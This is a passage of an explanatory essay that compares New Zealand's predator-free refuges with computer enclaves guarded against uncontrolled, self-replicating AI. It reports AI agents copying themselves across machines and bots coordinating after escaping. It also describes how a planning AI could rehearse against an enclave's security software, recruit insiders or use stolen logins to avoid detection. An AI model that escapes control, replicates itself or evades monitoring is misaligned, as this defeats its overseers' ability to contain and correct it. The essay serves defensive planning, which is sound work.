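Proposals for isolated computers are more modest and more detailed. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Sella Nevo and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, recommended strict isolation for the most valuable models to prevent theft. Its secure data centre would look much like the vetted one in the table above, but its purpose is to keep a model in.

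The case for an enclave is stronger if people can't clear uncontrolled AI from everywhere else. Michael Vermeer (2025), also at RAND, examined drastic ways to fight an AI that had spread around the world, including shutting down the entire internet and releasing other AI systems to hunt it, and concluded that these measures may not be enough.

Much of the disagreement arises because people have different kinds of AI in mind. Hassabis and Altman were talking about an AI more capable than its opponents, which would get into a refuge if it tried. The slow copies that Zhou and Freeman describe would occupy whatever badly secured devices they could reach, and would have no particular reason to attack a well-guarded network. Isolation is a reasonable defence against those copies, even if it would fail against the more capable AI.

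An enclave with a perfect barrier still depends on whatever it can't produce itself. A water plant could keep every AI copy, password thief and bribed contractor away from its pumps, but the pumps would still stop if an AI outside shut down the power grid and the plant's generators ran out of fuel.

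## Which lessons from the refuges apply to an enclave free of uncontrolled AI?

Most of what New Zealand has learned about guarding a boundary applies to an enclave, but lessons that depend on having time to respond often do not. A ship rat population takes about two months to double, but an AI could copy itself in under an hour, and it can also plan.

### Clearing the site first

Managers of a refuge have to remove every rat, because survivors breed. An enclave built from computers already in use has the same problem. A copy of an AI, or a hidden way of letting one back in, could remain in a backup, a router or an altered piece of hardware. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarises a year of investigations by the security firm Mandiant, describes a malicious program called BRICKSTORM that persists in this way. Attackers install it on network equipment, where it routinely survives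 a restart and a standard clean-up. The equipment has little storage and can't run ordinary security software, so investigators struggle to confirm that an intruder was ever there.

A surviving copy of an AI is more dangerous than a surviving rat, because any working copy can start a population, which a lone male rat can't do. Each copy is therefore as urgent to find as a pregnant stoat, which can also start a population alone. Waiting doesn't help much, because a copy saved on a disk can stay there indefinitely without leaving any sign, whereas surviving rats become easier to find as they breed.

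On the other hand, people building an enclave can start with new machines, whereas conservationists have to remove pests from an existing forest. The builders can also compare every file with an approved version and detect a change of a single character, which makes the check more sensitive than any tracking tunnel. The comparison is useless, though, if somebody has already tampered with the approved version.

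When managers find a pest in a refuge, they use DNA to tell whether it survived the eradication or arrived later. An enclave could use its logs of network activity for the same purpose. Kutscher reports that organisations typically keep logs for 90 days, while some BRICKSTORM intrusions lasted nearly 400 days. In those cases, the record of how the intruder got in was gone by the time anyone found it.

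### Gates and open holes

A network's boundary, like a fence, tends to fail where something has to pass through it. Kutscher reports that espionage groups target routers and the systems that let staff connect from outside, which usually lack the monitoring software found on laptops and servers. Attackers got in through software flaws in 32% of Mandiant's cases and by tricking people over the phone in 11%. Help desk staff who reset passwords are also part of the boundary, because some attackers phoned a company's help desk to get past its login checks.

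Animals usually find a hole in a fence within a day. Software attackers can be faster, because they may find a flaw before the defenders know it exists. Mandiant estimates that attackers now start using a flaw an average of seven days before the software's maker releases a fix. Once inside, intruders take 3.4 hours to reach the system that controls a company's logins, according to THISDAY's *Sophos Report* (2026), which summarises figures from the security company Sophos.

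Maungatautari's 90-minute rule works because a wire alerts staff when a tree is on the fence. The same rule would help an enclave if an alarm alerted staff to a cable left connected. It can't help with a flaw that nobody has discovered, so an enclave also needs internal barriers to keep an intruder that gets past the outer one from reaching everything.

### Finding a lone intruder

Intruders in Mandiant's 2025 cases went unnoticed for a median of two weeks. Researchers happened to take about as long to intercept half of the rats they released on islands. One copy of an AI produces less unusual activity than a hundred copies, just as one rat leaves fewer footprints than many. An AI may also be harder to recognise than a stoat among native birds, because an intruder with a stolen password looks like a member of staff.

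Isolating an enclave can make detection worse, because fewer outsiders would be in a position to notice a breach. Organisations found the first evidence themselves in only 52% of Mandiant's cases, and in the rest it came from outside. On Miramar, too, a member of the public raised the alarm.

An enclave could release test intruders more easily than an island can, because they wouldn't endanger rare birds. Security companies already employ "red teams" to attack their clients' networks with permission, and Kutscher says Mandiant's red teams now use some AI techniques. An enclave could run hundreds of such tests and measure what share of the intruders its guards detect. The guards would still need to contain any AI they used as a test.

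### How much of the time would an intruder be inside?

The formula for the share of time with an intruder present, 1 − exp(−*rT*), also applies to an enclave. Nobody knows *r*, the number of incursions a year, so the table uses three possible values. The figures for *T*, the length of each incursion, come from company networks, where most intruders so far have been people.

| Time inside | What the figure measures | One incursion in ten years | One a year | Five a year |
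|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | Sophos: median time to detection | 0.1% | 0.8% | 4% |
| 14 days | Mandiant: median time to detection | 0.4% | 4% | 17% |
| 122 days | Mandiant: median for espionage, and for North Koreans working in IT jobs | 3% | 28% | 81% |
| 247 days | IBM: mean time to identify and contain a breach | 7% | 49% | 97% |

IBM's figure, from SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, is 183 days to identify a breach plus 64 to contain it. It fits the formula best because *T* is the average time until somebody removes the intruder. The medians stop at detection and don't reflect how long the longest cases last. Sophos's low figure partly reflects faster defenders, particularly where an outside team monitors the network.

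An enclave's guards would probably be more careful than an average company's. But the intruders most like the ones they fear, such as spies and people hired under false names, also stay the longest. If one such intruder got in each year, the enclave would have an intruder inside more than a quarter of the time.

This calculation doesn't depend on how fast the intruder multiplies, but it assumes that every incursion ends. If one copy stays hidden from the guards forever, the enclave is occupied from then on, however short the other incursions are.

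### When doubling takes minutes

The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that Palisade Research's agent took about 50 minutes on average to make each successful copy. In Palisade's simulator, one agent becomes 13,000 in 12 hours, doubling about every 53 minutes. The researchers call this an upper limit. It assumes an endless supply of weakly defended computers, while a real AI would have to find machines with powerful enough processors.

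Spread may also slow as it continues. In the experiments by Air and colleagues, one of the larger Qwen models succeeded in 19% of attempts on the first computer in a chain, but only 9% on the second and 6% on the third, though each computer had a different weakness.

File transfer time is another limit. An expert quoted by Live Science puts one model's files at about 119 GB, which would take 16 minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second link. The 4 GB model that fits on a flash drive would take about half a minute. The copies on household devices that Zhou and Freeman describe are at the slow end and might double every few days.

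A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose a lone intruder has an even chance of going unnoticed for *M* days, and the population doubles every *D* days. If each copy is equally likely to give itself away, and does so independently of the others, the chance that somebody has noticed at least one reaches 50% when the number of copies is:

1 + 0.69 × *M* / *D*

The table uses Mandiant's median of 14 days for *M*. The last column shows how many copies there would be if guards took another 90 minutes to respond, as Maungatautari's crew may, and nothing else limited growth.

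| Doubling time | Copies when detection reaches even odds | Time since entry | Copies 90 minutes later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months (ship rats) | About 1 | 13 days | About 1 |
| 3 days | 4 | 6 days | 4 |
| 50 minutes | 280 | 7 hours | 980 |
| 5 minutes | 2,800 | 1 hour | More than 700 million |

An AI that copies itself faster is discovered sooner, but leaves far more copies to remove. It would run out of suitable computers long before it reached 700 million copies. Suppose an enclave has 100 computers that can run the model. If the number of copies doubles every 50 minutes, the AI fills them all in about five and a half hours, and there is only a 22% chance that anyone notices before then. Guards would probably notice within hours after that, but they would have to assume that every computer held a copy. An enclave with only four suitable computers would have at most four to clean, which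 is a good reason to keep powerful processors out of places that don't need them.

The model may be too optimistic because the copies are identical. A detector that misses one may miss them all, in which case more copies would not make discovery more likely. The model may also be too pessimistic because copying is conspicuous. Experts told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored network would probably generate a lot of suspicious traffic. An AI trying to stay hidden might therefore not copy itself at all, and guards would then have days or months to search but only one copy to find.

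Some practices from the refuges are too slow for uncontrolled AI whose copies double in number within minutes. Managers on Chalky Island could spend weeks confirming what had arrived and eight months changing their lures. An enclave's first response has to be automatic. For example, software could disconnect any computer making a large unapproved transfer. Automatic responses make false alarms more harmful. When a fern frond sets off Maungatautari's alarm, someone makes an unnecessary drive, but disconnecting the wrong computer at a water plant could stop the pumps.

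Fast copying also changes how managers should divide a budget. In Moore and colleagues' model, quarantine is the better use of money when even a brief incursion does serious damage. An AI that could fill an enclave overnight would do such damage, so the enclave's managers should spend a larger share of their budget on keeping it out than an island's managers would spend on keeping out rats.

### A boundary that needs constant improvement

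A fence's cost depends on its length, so large sanctuaries cost less per hectare. An enclave's boundary consists of connections, suppliers and people with access. Putting another thousand computers behind the same guarded link barely extends that boundary, but hiring one more contractor does extend it. A large enclave should therefore cost less per computer to protect, although a single breach would expose more.

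Refuges and enclaves both cost money indefinitely, but an enclave's costs will probably rise. Mice stay the same size, so a fence with 6 mm gaps will stop them as well in 2050 as it did in 2006. An enclave faces AI that improves every few months, so its managers can't build a barrier, maintain it for 25 years and then replace it.

Long quiet periods make that spending hard to defend. After several years without an incident, people guarding an enclave would face the same pressure to move staff elsewhere that led Predator Free Wellington to use fewer cameras on Miramar.

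### Fewer threats outside

If an uncontrolled AI attacks whatever computers it happens to find, removing 90% of its copies outside an enclave would help in the same way as trapping outside a fence, but only briefly. A population needs about 3.3 doublings to recover from a 90% loss. That takes more than six months for ship rats, but would take ten days for AI copies that double every three days and less than three hours for copies that double every 50 minutes.

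Deleting copies outside would therefore help for long only if people also secured the devices the copies had been running on. Unlike the stoats around Orokonui, an AI could also choose the enclave as a target. Deleting copies would not help much then, because a single capable attacker might be enough.

### One flaw, many enclaves

A single software flaw can open every enclave that uses the same software, whereas a falling tree breaks only one fence. Attackers already exploit such shared weaknesses. Kutscher describes intruders who broke into software suppliers, stole digital keys and used them to enter the networks of the suppliers' customers.

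Suppose ten enclaves each have a 10% chance of a breach in any year. If their risks are independent, all ten will be breached in the same year about once in ten billion years. If one percentage point of that 10% comes from a flaw they share, all ten will be breached in the same year about once a century. For the refuges, the closest equivalent to this shared risk is bird flu.

Spreading people or machines across several enclaves, as managers spread tīeke across refuges, protects them only if the enclaves run different software. Running different software costs more, and a little-used product may have flaws that nobody has looked for.

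Unlike tīeke, which find their own food, an enclave's computers also need spare parts, new data and software updates from outside. IBM's 2026 report ranks suppliers and business partners as the second most common way for attackers to get in, according to Cycode, a company that sells software security. Those breaches took an average of 258 days to identify and contain.

Software is harder to quarantine than luggage because a harmful change in an update may look like ordinary code, while an inspector who finds a mouse in a bag knows what it is. An enclave could hold each update for a few weeks to see whether it causes trouble elsewhere, as islands hold cargo in a sealed room. But if the update fixes a flaw that attackers are already using, the enclave remains vulnerable during the delay.

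### Intruders that plan

Rats learn to avoid traps they have met, but an AI could obtain the security software an enclave uses and practise against it until nothing raised an alarm. It could also recruit somebody inside or act remotely through a stolen login. The rat that evaded capture for 18 weeks died without passing on its skill, whereas TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* points out that digital systems can share a trick across a whole population at once. ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) reports that runaway bots reached the internet that summer and, in at least one case, coordinated with one another there.

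Past incursion rates are therefore much weaker evidence for an enclave than for a sanctuary. Zealandia's record of weasel incursions is a reasonable guide to next year because next year's weasels will be much the same. A model released tomorrow might differ from earlier ones, so an enclave's managers could infer little about its risk from five years without an incursion.

Software also gives defenders some advantages. When one enclave fixes a flaw, all the others can install the fix the same day, while mending Maungatautari's fence does nothing for Orokonui's. An enclave can also restore lost data from a clean backup, but the birds that died out on Big South Cape can't be brought back.

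### Is AI like an invasive species?

Writers have compared AI to invasive species for several years, usually to claim more than that guarded places are hard to defend. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that AIs "could become like an invasive species" and out-compete people. Hendrycks (2023) supports this in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* by arguing that natural selection acts on anything that varies and competes, and that it usually favours species that are selfish towards others.

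*How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species* (Perrigo, 2026) applied the comparison to OpenAI's agents after they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The same year, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry argued that any imperfect control over AI's reproduction will favour the systems best at escaping it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. They want human control of that reproduction to be "absolute and complete", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Sixty years of predator control in New Zealand suggest that this standard would be very hard to meet.

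In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry objects that today's AI is more like a domestic animal than a wild one. People decide which systems to copy, and they mostly choose helpful and obedient ones. Chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. Boudry and Simon Friederich had already made a fuller case in *The Selfish Machine*, but they conceded there that superintelligent AI reproducing without supervision could be a grave danger.

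Boudry thinks AI will probably escape human control and would then be very hard to stamp out. But he expects a long contest, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, rather than a catastrophe. One of his reasons is that predators rarely kill off all their prey. The birds that stoats wiped out on Secretary Island count against this argument. The rule holds best where predator and prey have evolved together, which an invasive species and its prey have not. Boudry's point about defenders is stronger, because security engineers, unlike birds, can change their defences within a few years.

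In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that AI systems have already copied themselves in experiments, and that the possible harm is too great to wait for certainty. They note that scientists knew before COVID-19 how new animal viruses could reach people, and that stricter rules could have constrained those routes. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) accept the distinction between AI that people breed and AI that evolves in the open, but say regulators can't use it until somebody defines measurable thresholds.

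Other critics think the whole discussion goes beyond the evidence. Rohlf (2024) complained that fears of self-replicating AI rarely took account of how computers work or what replication would cost. Furze (2026), in *Rogue AI*, argues that none of that year's incidents involved a truly rogue AI, and finds them worrying for that reason.

An enclave's managers don't need to settle much of this dispute, because they have to stop a copy wherever it came from. For them, the best argument against the comparison with refuges is that better comparisons exist. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, an AI specialist, told Live Science that Palisade's agent was "more a worm with a planner attached". Security engineers have decades of experience with worms, which are programs that spread by themselves, and with human intruders. Both resemble an uncontrolled AI more closely than a stoat does, so figures for how often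 intruders get in and how long they stay should come from computer networks rather than islands.

The best argument for learning from the refuges is that their managers have spent decades publicly trying to keep intruders at zero. Most companies try only to limit their losses, and few publish their failures. New Zealand's records include mistakes such as changing a response team every two weeks or not saving for the next fence. People guarding an enclave could make the same mistakes, whatever they were keeping out.
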